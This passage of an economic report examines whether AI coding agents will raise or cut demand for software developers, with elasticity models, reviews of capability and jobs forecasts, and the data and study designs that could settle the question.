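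Bessen explains the change by supposing that people buy a product for every use that is worth more to them than the price. If the value of 100 possible programs to customers were spread evenly between zero and $100,000, customers would buy 25 of them at a price of $75,000. Cutting the price by a fifth, to $60,000, would raise sales to 40 programs and total spending from $1.875 million to $2.4 million, which would pay for 28 percent more developers at the same salary. At a price of $25,000, customers would already buy 75 programs. Another cut of a fifth, to $20,000, would add only five sales and lower total spending from $1.875 million to $1.6 million, which would pay for about 15 percent fewer developers.

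Nobody knows where software is on this path. Fortune similarly asks whether lower prices for legal memos and financial models will reveal unmet demand, or whether AI will do the existing work with fewer people. Unlike cloth, software can keep changing. *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* suggests that agents could adapt programs to new circumstances after release, which would give customers a reason to keep paying for changes. In 2019, Bessen expected demand elasticities in fields already using computers to decline only modestly over ten or twenty years. That is reassuring if AI lowers prices gradually, but a very rapid fall could use up the unmet demand much sooner.

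### Who would do the extra work?

Customers could want far more software without needing more developers, if agents do the additional work. Bessen's formula assumes that every unit of software still requires some of a developer's time. He acknowledges that without this assumption, demand no longer affects employment.

*Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) states the requirement more precisely: demand for the work must be elastic, and technology must not easily replace the worker. The second part depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, this time between AI and developers. In a standard model where firms produce software with developers and AI, a fall in the cost of AI changes developer employment according to

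L = L₀ × c^(σ − e)

where c is the cost of software relative to its original level. Employment rises only if e is greater than σ. When σ is 1, the result is the same as in Bessen's formula.

If AI reduces the cost of software by 20 percent, so that c is 0.8, and the demand elasticity is 1.5, customers buy 40 percent more software. Developer employment then rises by 25 percent if σ is 0.5, meaning that developers are hard to replace, but falls by 54 percent if σ is 5.

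Bessen replies that people are still needed to design new products and check that software does what it should. He also found that only one of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 largely because of automation. This suggests that developers are unlikely to disappear soon, but employment can fall a long way before an occupation disappears. Developers also no longer check all the code AI writes, and σ will probably rise as agents become more reliable.

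Customers might also write the software themselves. An accountant who builds an invoicing tool with an agent creates more software, but official statistics still count them as an accountant. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) reviews early evidence from related markets. Demand for easily automated freelance work has weakened relative to demand for manual skills, and activity on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, fell further after ChatGPT appeared. Neither result shows that customers have replaced developers, since freelance tasks can also disappear or move to other suppliers.

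Many homemade programs would never have been worth paying a developer to write, so they take no work away from developers. An employee's experiment could even create work if it becomes important enough for the company to pay a developer to maintain it. *The Customer Is the Builder* therefore recommends measuring how long people keep using and maintaining such programs instead of counting new ones.

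Some of the optimism comes from companies with a financial interest in it. Willison (2026) advises caution about the views of GitLab, whose share price fell from about $52 to $26 in a year. GitLab sells tools to software developers and its revenue depends on their number growing, so it has a strong incentive to believe that agents will increase that number. It may be right, but its forecast adds little to the evidence.

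### Is spending on AI supporting demand for now?

Developers may be benefiting from an investment boom that has little to do with cheaper software. According to the Federal Reserve (2026), the largest builders of AI data centers spent about $156 billion on property and equipment in the first quarter of 2026. If investors became less willing to fund AI, some developers who build AI products would lose their jobs, even if demand for other software kept growing.

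Most of the money in the AI boom pays for buildings and equipment, not developers, and Crane and Soto estimate that AI companies employ less than 2 percent of US coders. The boom therefore cannot explain why millions of developers still have jobs. It could explain more of the recent growth in developer jobs, because a small addition to total employment can be a large share of one year's increase. Firms in other industries are also hiring people to introduce AI, and that work may shrink once the systems are in place.

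### What the rebound in postings can show

Software job postings have risen since early 2025 while total job postings have fallen, as we would expect if agents were increasing the demand for developers. This is also evidence that agents are not already replacing developers so quickly that firms have stopped looking for them.

Software's share of job postings has risen more consistently in English-speaking countries than elsewhere. Indeed Hiring Lab suggests this may be because companies and workers there adopted coding agents earlier. The pattern offers some support for the idea that agents increase demand for developers. But English-speaking countries also have many of the world's AI and technology hubs, so a boom in AI investment would produce the same pattern.

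Job postings cannot show whether customers are buying more software because it is cheaper. A firm may advertise because it has new projects, because a developer has left, or because it had postponed hiring since 2022. The US tax change of July 2025 also made developers cheaper to employ. Because senior roles account for most of the increase in postings, even a real rise in demand for developers might create few openings for beginners.

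## Can a trend in AI capability be used to forecast developer jobs?

METR's time horizons have grown at a fairly regular rate for years, so one could try to extend the trend to estimate when agents will be able to do a developer's whole job. Since early 2025, forecasters have published predictions with specific dates about both AI systems and jobs, and a few are now old enough to check.

### Capability forecasts from 2026

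On January 14, 2026, Cotra forecast on the blog Planned Obsolescence that METR's 50% time horizon, the length of task that the best model completes half the time, would be 24 hours at the end of the year. The longest horizon METR had reported by then was 4 hours 49 minutes. She gave a 20% chance that the figure would be below 15 hours and a 20% chance that it would be above about 40. Extending the long-run trend gave a little under 20 hours, but she forecast more because progress might have sped up.

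Within weeks, METR estimated a time horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Measured in doublings, the increase was more than half of what Cotra had expected for the whole year. She wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her software forecasts "already feel much too conservative". She now guessed that by December "AI agents will have a time horizon of over 100 hours", if it could still be measured.

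So far the January forecast has held up better than the revision. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on METR's new, harder tasks, with a doubling time of about 3.6 months. At that rate, public models would pass 100 hours around June 2027. The comparison is loose because METR changed the tasks and AI companies have stronger unreleased models.

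The panel surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) underestimated progress more clearly. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, 2026, and included AI experts, members of the public and superforecasters, who have strong records in forecasting. They predicted how long the longest time horizon at 80 percent success would be by the end of the year, from a starting point of 1.5 hours. The median answer was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

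The same experts' median forecast for an 80 percent horizon of eight hours was 2030, and the superforecasters' was 2028. Eight hours is about 1.4 doublings above the Mythos figure. Even at the seven-month doubling time that METR first measured, models would reach it in early 2027. The experts either expected a sharp slowdown or did not extend the trend.

On November 10, 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group that publishes AI scenarios and timelines, released *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update predicted that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" "will likely arrive at some point in 2027" unless companies or governments deliberately slow development. This is roughly the point at which an AI company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The update also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate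 all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

Their main evidence was METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. From it, they calculated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been under 4 percent in the most aggressive version of their model. However, METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic had redacted could plausibly be interpreted in several ways.

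### Forecasts about code and jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known forecast about programming at the Council on Foreign Relations on March 10, 2025. He said he thought AI would be writing 90 percent of code in three to six months, and that in twelve months it might be writing "essentially all of the code".

Both dates passed before the forecast came true. Seven months after the forecast, Redwood Research doubted in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* that it had come true, even on a generous reading that applied it to Anthropic alone. Anthropic reported that AI wrote more than 80 percent of its code in May 2026. The share elsewhere was probably much lower. According to Tech Times UK's *Is the Entry-Level Tech Job Dying?* (2026), GitHub reported in October 2026 that AI agents took part in one in three pull requests, up from fewer than one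 in ten a year earlier.

In the same answer, Amodei said that as long as programmers still had to do some parts of the work, such as overall design, "human productivity will actually be enhanced", so he was not predicting fewer programmers in the short run. On May 28, 2025, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reported his forecast about jobs, that "AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs" and raise unemployment to "10-20% in the next one to five years".

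That period runs until May 2030, so the forecast could still come true, but the early end of the range has passed without any such rise. Fortune (2026) reported in July on an essay by Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, who argued that AI had caused no material increase in US unemployment. The unemployment rate for all workers was 4.3 percent in 2025, less than half of Amodei's lower figure.

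The scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, published April 3, 2025) has been more accurate about junior developers. Its chapter on late 2026, "AI Takes Some Jobs", describes a job market for junior software engineers that "is in turmoil" because "the AIs can do everything taught by a CS degree". In the scenario, people who can "manage and quality-control teams of AIs" are in great demand.

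The passage got the direction right, since firms are hiring fewer beginners, and senior roles and jobs with AI in the title account for much of the recent growth in software postings. But it gave no number for "turmoil", and employment of young developers had been falling since late 2022, so it partly described a trend already under way. AI probably does not explain all of that trend. In OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026), Brynjolfsson said AI is "not the whole story, but it's part of the story".

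In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panelists predicted what share of new hires at the top 15 technology companies would have a year of experience or less. The median expert expected the share to stay close to its current low level through 2040. Some panelists gave AI as a reason.

The official US forecast is much less drastic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics, in a page last changed on August 27, 2026, projects that the number of software developers will rise from 1,717,800 in 2025 to 1,892,600 in 2035, a gain of 174,700 jobs, or about 10 percent. It also projects 10 percent growth for the wider group that includes testers, which it calls "much faster than the average". The only reasons it gives are demand for new software for AI, robotics and connected devices, and more spending on security.

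The Bureau has become less optimistic, though. Its previous projection, in O*NET OnLine's *National Employment Trends*, was 16 percent growth from 2024 to 2034, to 1,961,400 jobs. Its new projection for 2035 is 68,800 jobs below that. An older figure, in BHEF's *What Occupational Trends and Jobs Are Expected to See the Most Growth*, was 26 percent growth by 2032.

It is too early to judge any of these long-run figures. The Bureau's count of developers rose 1.4 percent from 2024 to 2025, close to the 1.5 percent a year that the 16 percent projection implied, but that count is slow to reflect changes.

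### Have capability forecasts been too slow and job forecasts too fast?

This pattern fits 2026 much better than 2025. Cotra found that her December 2024 forecasts for 2025 had overestimated progress on nearly every benchmark. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace in the *AI 2027* scenario, a figure they later revised to 75 percent. The scenario had predicted a score of 85 percent on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5 percent. In a separate survey, forecasters expected 88 percent by the end of the year, and the result was 81 percent.

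Some forecasters have overestimated AI progress at one point and underestimated it at another. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, had seen good arguments for very fast progress, which might have meant an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. METR's original estimate for GPT-5, released that month, was 2 hours 17 minutes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress in 2026 by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3.

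The AI Futures Project has also moved its forecasts both later and earlier. In its scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over all coding in March 2027. By early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" was late 2029, and in April he moved it to mid-2028 (AI Futures Project, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The group's November forecast was again close to the original scenario.

Forecasts can also underestimate AI's practical effects. Cotra predicted that the leading AI companies' combined annualized revenue would reach about $17 billion in December 2025, but it reached $30.5 billion. She suspects that part of the miss came from a survey that gave her too low a starting figure. Still, revenue reflects what firms do with AI more directly than benchmark scores do, and it grew faster than she expected while benchmark scores rose more slowly than she expected.

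The record of job forecasts is far too short to show a pattern. Amodei's forecast about code is the only one that has reached its deadline, and it was about who writes code, not who has a job. The *AI 2027* passage is so vague that it can only be scored as right in direction. The capability forecasts have a slightly longer record, but they aren't independent, since nearly all of them rely on METR's measurements.

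### An illustrative forecast

A small calculation shows how much a forecast of developer jobs depends on things other than AI capability. It uses round numbers for illustration and is not a prediction.

Suppose that over three years, 60 percent of developers start using AI tools that raise their output by 25 percent. Average output per developer, A, rises by 15 percent (0.6 × 25). Suppose also that the elasticity of demand, e, is 0.5. If companies pass on the whole saving, employment relative to a world without AI is

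L = A^(e − 1) = 1.15^(−0.5) ≈ 0.93

After three years, employment is 6.7 percent lower than it would have been without AI, a reduction of about 2.3 percent a year. Before ChatGPT, coder employment was growing by 4.9 percent a year. If that growth would have continued without AI, employment still grows by about 2.5 percent a year with it. After three years there are 7.6 percent more jobs, which would look like healthy growth to anyone who saw only headcount, but there would have been 15.4 percent more without AI.

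The table changes one input at a time. The gains of 7 and 36 percent are the ends of the range calculated earlier for whole projects. A gain of 100 percent is near the low end of what Kwa thinks likely for researchers at Anthropic.

| Input changed | AI's effect on jobs after three years | AI's effect per year | Total change in jobs after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −6.7% | −2.3% | +7.6% |
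| 30% of developers use the tools | −3.6% | −1.2% | +11.3% |
| All developers use the tools | −10.6% | −3.7% | +3.2% |
| Users' output rises 7% | −2.0% | −0.7% | +13.1% |
| Users' output rises 36% | −9.3% | −3.2% | +4.7% |
| Users' output rises 100% | −20.9% | −7.5% | −8.7% |
| Elasticity is 0 | −13.0% | −4.6% | +0.4% |
| Elasticity is 1.5 | +7.2% | +2.4% | +23.8% |
| Companies pass on half the saving | −10.1% | −3.5% | +3.8% |
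| Jobs would have grown 1% a year without AI | −6.7% | −2.3% | −3.9% |

The elasticity of demand affects the outcome most, and it is the input economists know least about. Moving it from 0 to 1.5 changes the outcome by 23 percentage points, and no other input here can turn AI's effect from a loss into a gain.

Whether the total number of jobs rises or falls depends on how fast it would have grown without AI. In the starting case, jobs increase only if that growth would have been more than 2.4 percent a year. The 4.9 percent rate comes from a period that included the pandemic hiring boom, and it covers all coders, not just developers. The slower growth since 2022 is no better as an estimate, because AI may already have reduced it.

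The gain in output matters less within the range for ordinary projects, but a doubling of output would outweigh even 4.9 percent growth. A forecast of AI capability mainly helps estimate this gain and, less directly, how many developers use the tools. Someone who knew the time horizon for every month until 2030 would still have to guess the elasticity, the growth rate without AI and how much of the saving companies would keep.

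The starting case, in which AI slows job growth by about 2.4 points a year, also happens to fall within Crane and Soto's estimated slowdown of 2.2 to 3.2 points for coders. This is not much support for the illustration, since other inputs would have given a different number. Developers probably also gained less than 25 percent from the tools of 2023 and 2024.

### Why doublings do not produce steady job losses

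A time horizon that doubles every few months need not remove a fixed percentage of jobs with each doubling, because AI speeds up only part of a developer's work. Suppose coding is 30 percent of every developer's time, all developers use AI, and each doubling makes coding 1.5 times as fast. Nobody has measured how coding speed changes with the time horizon, and the real relationship could be quite different. With an elasticity of 0.5 and the whole saving passed on, the effect on jobs would be as follows.

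| Doublings of the time horizon | Speed-up on coding | Rise in output per developer | AI's effect on jobs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 11% | −5.1% |
| 2 | 2.25 | 20% | −8.7% |
| 3 | 3.4 | 27% | −11.2% |
| 4 | 5.1 | 32% | −12.9% |
| Coding takes no time | no limit | 43% | −16.3% |

The first doubling removes 5.1 percent of jobs, and the fourth removes only another 1.7 percentage points. Later doublings have little effect on employment unless agents take over some of the other 70 percent of the job.

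Agents are taking over more of developers' work, and this can make job losses speed up again. If agents did half of all the work and their half took developers no time, each developer would produce twice as much. At 70 percent, each would produce 3.3 times as much, and at 90 percent, ten times. Going from 30 to 50 percent raises output per developer by 40 percent, but going from 70 to 90 percent triples it. The effect on jobs therefore depends on which tasks are left for people, and the time horizon does not measure that.

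The AI Futures Project has had a similar problem with its own forecasts. It used METR's time horizons to estimate when the Automated Coder would arrive, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear what horizon corresponds to this point, or whether any finite horizon does. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, which is closer to what an employer cares about.

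Even an exact date for the Automated Coder would not be enough to forecast layoffs. The definition compares a company with engineers but no AI to one with AI but no engineers. A company past this point might still keep all its engineers, because engineers and AI together could be worth more than either alone.

### What would make the effect sudden?

The most important threshold is when agents can handle whole projects without a person reviewing the work. Until then, strong demand for software can support employment even if each developer produces ten times as much. With a demand elasticity of 1.5, a tenfold rise in output per developer would roughly triple the number of jobs. After that, extra demand no longer creates work for developers. Amodei described the same process in his 2025 talk, saying that people would keep small "islands" of work for a while, but "eventually all those little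 islands will get picked off by AI systems".

A small improvement on each step can turn an agent that usually fails at whole projects into one that usually succeeds. Suppose a project takes 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and the agent never corrects itself. An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time finishes 37 percent of such projects. At 99.9 percent per step it finishes 90 percent, and at 99.99 percent it finishes 99 percent. Real agents fix many of their own mistakes, so these completion rates are too low.

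A firm can also stop reviewing an AI agent's code changes abruptly. If a review costs $200 and would prevent an error that costs $10,000, reviewing is worthwhile as long as more than 2 percent of the changes contain such an error. The firm would keep reviewing if the error rate fell from 6 to 3 percent, but if it then fell to 1 percent, reviews would cost more than they save, and the firm could drop them for thousands of changes at once.

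Firms would reach this point at different times. A bank might lose millions from an error that a game studio could fix the next morning, so the bank would keep its reviewers longer. Employment across the economy would then fall more gradually than at any one firm. But many firms use the same few models, so a single release could take many of them past the threshold within months. The change would be larger if AI companies had held back their strongest models for a long time before release.

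Time horizons may stop growing at a regular rate. Cotra describes a conjecture by Tom, a colleague at METR, that a task's difficulty is better measured by the calendar time a large team needs than by the time one person needs. The two are nearly the same for the short tasks in METR's suite, but they differ on long projects that a team can divide up. If the conjecture is right, agents that improve at a constant rate on team time would improve faster and faster on METR's measure, which uses one person's time. Cotra wrote that this made it very hard to put an upper limit on AI's software ability by the end of 2026.

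Another threshold is the rate at which developers leave the occupation, which the Bureau projects at 4 to 5 percent a year. If employers need 3 percent fewer developers each year, they can cut staff by not replacing everyone who leaves, but if they need 10 percent fewer, they have to dismiss people. Even if employers' needs change smoothly, layoffs could appear to begin suddenly after years of slow hiring.

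## What evidence would settle the question?

Six things could explain why developer jobs are still growing, though slowly, while AI has become much better at coding. Benchmark results may transfer poorly to real projects, bottlenecks such as code review may absorb the time saved, or too few developers may use the tools heavily. Cheaper software may be creating enough demand to keep developers employed. Interest rates, overhiring and the tax rule may have slowed job growth independently of AI. Finally, AI may already be reducing employment by slowing hiring, which barely shows in total headcount.

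Slow headcount growth is consistent with all six explanations, so we need to look at other trends to tell them apart. The table treats each explanation in isolation, though several are probably true at once.

| Explanation | Output per developer | Software prices | Hiring by age | Separations | Early and late adopters of AI | Today's data cannot separate it from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak transfer from benchmarks | Little change, even for heavy users | Old trend | No AI effect at any age | No change | No lasting difference | Bottlenecks, slow adoption |
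| Bottlenecks | Much more code, little more finished software | Old trend or slightly faster fall | Fewer jobs that are mostly coding, more for reviewers | No change | Early adopters gain only after they reorganize | Weak transfer, slow adoption |
| Slow adoption | Large gains for a minority | Fall first at heavy users | Changes only at adopters | No change yet | Large gap that closes as late adopters catch up | Weak transfer, bottlenecks |
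| Growing demand | Large gains | Fall quickly, and sales rise faster | Rises, probably for experienced developers first | Fewer layoffs, more resignations | Early adopters hire more | Non-AI causes |
| Non-AI causes | No link to AI | Follow pay and interest rates | Falls and recovers with the economy | Layoffs rise in bad years | Both groups follow the same path | Growing demand, effect hidden in hiring |
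| Effect hidden in hiring | Moderate gains | Modest fall | Falls for beginners, steady for others | No change | Early adopters cut junior hiring first | Non-AI causes |

If AI agents produce a lot of code but little finished software, their benchmark skills may transfer poorly to real work, or bottlenecks such as code review may hold the work up. Most studies count code, so they can't distinguish these explanations, but data on code reviews would show which is right. If transfer is weak, reviewers reject the agents' work or spend hours repairing it. If review is the bottleneck, they accept most of the work but can't keep up, and output should jump when the firm assigns more people to review.

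In a national average, slow adoption looks the same as a small effect on everyone. If a fifth of developers produce 25 percent more and the rest gain nothing, average output rises by 5 percent, just as it would if every developer gained 5 percent. Telling these cases apart requires data on who uses AI. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026), based on a survey of US workers, found that in most of the occupations where people use generative AI, fewer than half of the workers do. Exposure scores accounted for only part of the differences in use between occupations, so researchers who rely on them can mistake low use for weak tools.

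High interest rates and AI could each lead firms to hire fewer beginners. If early and late adopters of AI were similar to begin with, comparing them can separate the two causes, because both groups face the same interest rates. Recovery from the 2022 slump and cheaper software could each lead firms to advertise more developer jobs. To separate those causes, economists would need to know whether sales grew most for the products whose prices fell most, and the official price index is too crude for that.

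### What the household survey can detect

Crane and Soto estimated a slowdown of 3.2 points a year for coders, with a standard error of 0.64 points, which is roughly how far noise would typically push the estimate from the true value. By convention, an estimate is statistically significant if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, or about 1.25 points here.

A true slowdown of 1.2 points would still escape notice half the time, because noise would push the estimate below the cutoff as often as above it. To find a slowdown four times out of five, the true value has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

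(1.96 + 0.84) × 0.64 ≈ 1.8 points a year

If job growth slowed by 1.2 points a year for three years, there would be about 200,000 fewer coder jobs than otherwise. A slowdown of 1.8 points a year would mean about 300,000 fewer. In the previous section's illustrative forecast, AI slowed job growth by 2.3 points a year. The survey would detect an effect that large across all coders about 95 percent of the time. If only 30 percent of developers used the tools, the effect would be 1.2 points and the chance of detecting it a little under half. If the tools raised users' output by only 7 percent, the effect would be 0.7 points and the chance about one in five.

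More years of data help a great deal, because the standard error of a growth rate shrinks roughly with the length of the period to the power of 1.5. But the data since ChatGPT cover both code completion and coding agents, so testing whether growth changed again when agents spread requires starting a new, much shorter period. The table gives estimates for both periods, using January 2026 as an approximate date for the spread of agents. It assumes that the survey stays as noisy and that errors in one month do not persist for long. If they do persist, the later rows are too optimistic.

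| Growth rates compared | Data until | Standard error | Significant if the estimate is above | Reliably detected if the true change is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before and after November 2022 | early 2026 | 0.64 | 1.2 | 1.8 |
| Before and after November 2022 | end of 2027 | 0.35 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Before and after November 2022 | end of 2028 | 0.29 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| From late 2022 to 2025, and from 2026 | end of 2027 | 1.4 | 2.8 | 4.0 |
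| From late 2022 to 2025, and from 2026 | end of 2028 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.6 |

By the end of 2027, the survey could reliably show an effect of agents only if they changed coders' employment growth by at least 4 percentage points a year, which is more than the entire slowdown since ChatGPT.

These figures account only for random noise in a fairly large group. Software developers make up about 37 percent of coders, so a comparison of developers alone would be about 1.6 times as noisy. A slowdown since 2022 would then have to be nearly 3 points to be detected reliably.

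Young developers are much harder to track with the household survey. Goldschlag (2026), in *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, considers the survey unsuitable for studying programmers aged 22 to 25, and a rough calculation supports him. The survey covers about 60,000 of some 130 million US households, or one in 2,200. Even if every household answered, only about 1,000 of the 2.25 million employed developers would be in the sample in a given month. If young people make up the same share of developers as of all workers, 7.6 percent, about 80 of those would be aged 22 to 25. The margin of error for a group this small is more than 20 percent either way, about as large as the fall in young developers' employment that the payroll study found. Averaging over a year reduces the error less than it would with a new sample each month, because households answer for four months, leave for eight and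 return for four, so many of the same people are interviewed repeatedly.

The survey is also getting worse. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Leading Economists Call for More Data on AI and Jobs* (2025), a letter from economists, notes that response rates have fallen significantly over a decade and that the sample last grew in 2001. The federal shutdown left October 2025 without data. Estimating one month out of 133 hardly affects the trend since 2022, but it makes it harder to date a change in late 2025, when coding agents were reaching large firms.

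Occupational categories cause a slower problem. Crane and Soto use occupation codes that stay the same over time, which keeps the series continuous but forces new kinds of job into old categories. Coders' jobs may also change until they no longer count as coding. For example, a developer who now supervises AI agents and reports being an "information systems manager" leaves the coder group, because that occupation's programming score is just below the cutoff. The survey's count of coders would then fall by one, although nobody lost a job.

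The American Community Survey is much larger and could have helped measure small groups. But in June 2026 the Commerce Department issued an order restricting how the Census Bureau may protect privacy in published data. According to APDU's *Explaining Department Administrative Order* (2026), the order has delayed the survey's data indefinitely.

### Stronger study designs

The most direct test would be to repeat the contract-review comparison for coding agents. Raymond and Dillon, who made the comparison for Copilot, point out that software companies sell new products, upgrades and larger usage allowances through existing contracts, whose review dates are set in advance. Researchers could therefore compare firms whose reviews came soon after August 2025 with firms still waiting for theirs.

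The design would measure what agents add to earlier AI tools, since most of these firms already have Copilot. It works less well if keen managers buy agents without waiting for a review. It also loses its comparison group within about a year, because reviews are yearly and nearly every firm will have had one by then. The design therefore suits hiring, which changes quickly, better than headcount.

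A review led only 19 percent of firms to buy Copilot, so the study could have reliably detected a loss of technical staff only if it was about 26 percent or more among adopters in a year. If reviews persuaded 40 percent of firms to buy agents, a study could reliably detect a loss of about 13 percent. A sample four times as large would halve the smallest detectable loss in either case.

Payroll records linked to records of AI use would cover more firms over a longer period. Goldschlag proposes matching AI companies' business customers to the government's employment records under its privacy rules, much as the Census Bureau already matches patent holders. Researchers could then see hires and separations by age at firms that pay for AI, and whether firms that spend more see larger changes. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Understanding AI's Labor Market Impacts* suggests similar agreements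 with ADP, LinkedIn, Revelio Labs and Indeed. Linked records alone would not make adopters comparable with other firms, but adding each firm's contract dates would partly solve that problem.

Trials of productivity have to be bearable for the people in them. METR, whose follow-up trial failed because developers would not give up AI, is considering several changes:

- Shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, would make developers more willing to follow the rules.
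- Fixed tasks would stop developers from holding back the work on which AI helps most, but the tasks might not resemble their own work.
- Assigning each developer to work either always or never with AI would also stop them from choosing tasks to suit the rules. But more developers would refuse to take part, and the results would be less precise.

Comparing separate groups of developers loses considerable precision because developers differ in speed. For example, if the natural logarithm of the time developers need for the same task has a standard deviation of 0.5, a developer one standard deviation slower than typical takes about 1.65 times as long. A trial would then need about 80 developers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 1.25-fold speed-up, and about 430 in each group for a 1.1-fold speed-up. METR's second trial had 57 developers in total.

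Researchers could also compare a new agent with last year's, so that nobody has to work without AI. Such a trial would measure the gain from one generation of tools to the next, and a series of them would show whether better benchmark scores still bring faster work. The trial at the Indian IT company already includes a weaker and a stronger AI.

None of these trials would show whether a firm ends up with more software. To find that out, researchers would have to measure the same teams repeatedly over several years. The study of 802 developers at a business software company did this, but it measured output by counting merged pull requests. A better study would have outside engineers judge a random sample of each team's finished work every quarter, without knowing when the team did it or whether it used AI. They would estimate the size of each piece and check whether customers still used it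 six months later. If the firm gave new agents to some teams a few months before others, researchers could use the later teams to estimate what would have happened without the agents.

### What governments are adding to the data

The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey is the main official source on firms' use of AI. The Bureau sends it to about 200,000 businesses every two weeks, and Goldschlag puts the response rate at 10 to 15 percent. Its latest supplement covers AI use in 15 business functions, changes to workflows, and reasons for not using AI (Census Bureau, *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users*, 2026).

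Changes in wording have made the survey a less reliable record of adoption over time. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) describes two such changes. In November 2025, the Bureau stopped asking whether firms used AI to produce goods or services and began asking whether they used it in any business function. The shutdown interrupted this survey too, from October 1 to November 13, 2025, according to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology*, so the two versions of the question do not overlap. Among firms with at least 250 employees, the share answering yes rose from about 12 percent in September 2025 to about 30 percent in February 2026, but it is not known how much of that rise was real growth. By October 2026, the share was 40.7 percent. That month the Bureau replaced "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" to comply with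 an executive order, which may change the answers again.

Learn Laws' *Census Bureau Seeks Public Input on Expanded Business Survey* (2026) reports that the Census Bureau plans to make three questions permanent for firms that use AI. They cover the use of generative AI, its effect on the total number of employees and its effect on new employees. The question about new employees is the most useful for testing whether an effect is hidden in hiring, although it will not separate developers from other staff.

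The largest gap in the official data is workers' occupations. *What can federal data collection tell policymakers and researchers about artificial intelligence* (Beech, 2026) explains that employers report every employee's earnings to their state each quarter, and the Census Bureau links these reports so that researchers can follow people from job to job. The linked records show each worker's industry but not their occupation. The monthly survey of job openings, hires and separations also doesn't record occupation.

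Goldschlag proposes adding occupations to the wage records, either from tax returns or by having states collect them, as Washington State has begun to do. Researchers could then count nearly all developers hired by US employers, by age and quarter. Beech puts the delay in the linked records at four to six months, and Goldschlag estimates about nine months for the published tables. Goldschlag also suggests adding a national directory of new hires, to which employers must report within 20 days.

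In March 2026, nine senators asked for the job openings survey to record the occupations of people who are hired or leave their jobs, and how many hires and layoffs result from AI (Office of Senator Mark Warner, 2026). The Foundation for American Innovation objects in *Improving Federal Survey Data Collection on AI's Workforce Impacts* (2026) that only 7,000 to 8,000 businesses complete that survey each month and that longer forms could drive some of them away. It prefers better wage records and has drafted three monthly questions on AI use for the household survey. The questions would link a person's AI use to their hours and pay, but they would not enlarge the sample of developers.

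Companies will provide some of the data. Axios' *Labor Department taps tech giants for AI jobs data* (2026) reports that the Labor Department has signed agreements with companies including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Amazon, and that it will publish the findings. The usefulness of the findings will depend on whether researchers can check the underlying records, since the companies have an interest in the conclusions.

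### Why layoff announcements are weak evidence

Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley have proposed a law that would require major companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department. According to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Senators Seek Data on Potential AI Job Losses*, the bill was still in committee after the senators' letter of March 2026. A public list would be easier to use than scattered press releases, but it would depend on companies' own explanations for the cuts.

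When a company attributes layoffs to AI, it may mean that an AI system now does the work or that the company needs money for AI. A firm that dismisses 500 developers costing $200,000 a year each frees $100 million annually, which it could spend on data centers without automating any of the developers' tasks. SIEPR reports that some layoffs attributed to AI appear to come from a wish to free cash for AI investment, and others from overhiring during the pandemic. Executives also have a reason to prefer the AI explanation, because it makes the company look modern and efficient, while blaming overhiring would mean admitting a mistake. Other companies may leave AI out to avoid bad publicity, so company statements could overstate or understate AI's role in layoffs.

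Companies' confidential reports to the government are much less dramatic. In the Census Bureau's survey from November 2025 to February 2026, 2.0 percent of firms said AI had reduced their employment in the previous six months and 2.3 percent said AI had increased it, according to *AI and Employment* (Tabarrok, 2026). Two years earlier, the figures were 2.6 and 2.8 percent. These are also self-assessments, and Goldschlag expects such answers to become less reliable as firms use AI for longer. A manager who has bought AI tools, reorganized three teams and lost a large customer can't easily tell which of these changed the number of staff.

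Layoff data would also miss the effect with the best evidence, which is reduced hiring. Raymond and Dillon found fewer hires but no rise in separations, and companies do not announce decisions not to recruit junior developers. Layoffs could therefore stay near zero while AI closed off many entry-level jobs.

Official layoff notices would not supply the missing evidence. Beech notes that larger employers must give advance notice of mass layoffs, but the notices go to state and local governments, not the federal government, and they leave out remote workers and small employers. A company's claim that it cut jobs because of AI is more convincing if its software output holds up after the cuts and it doesn't refill the same jobs within a year or two.

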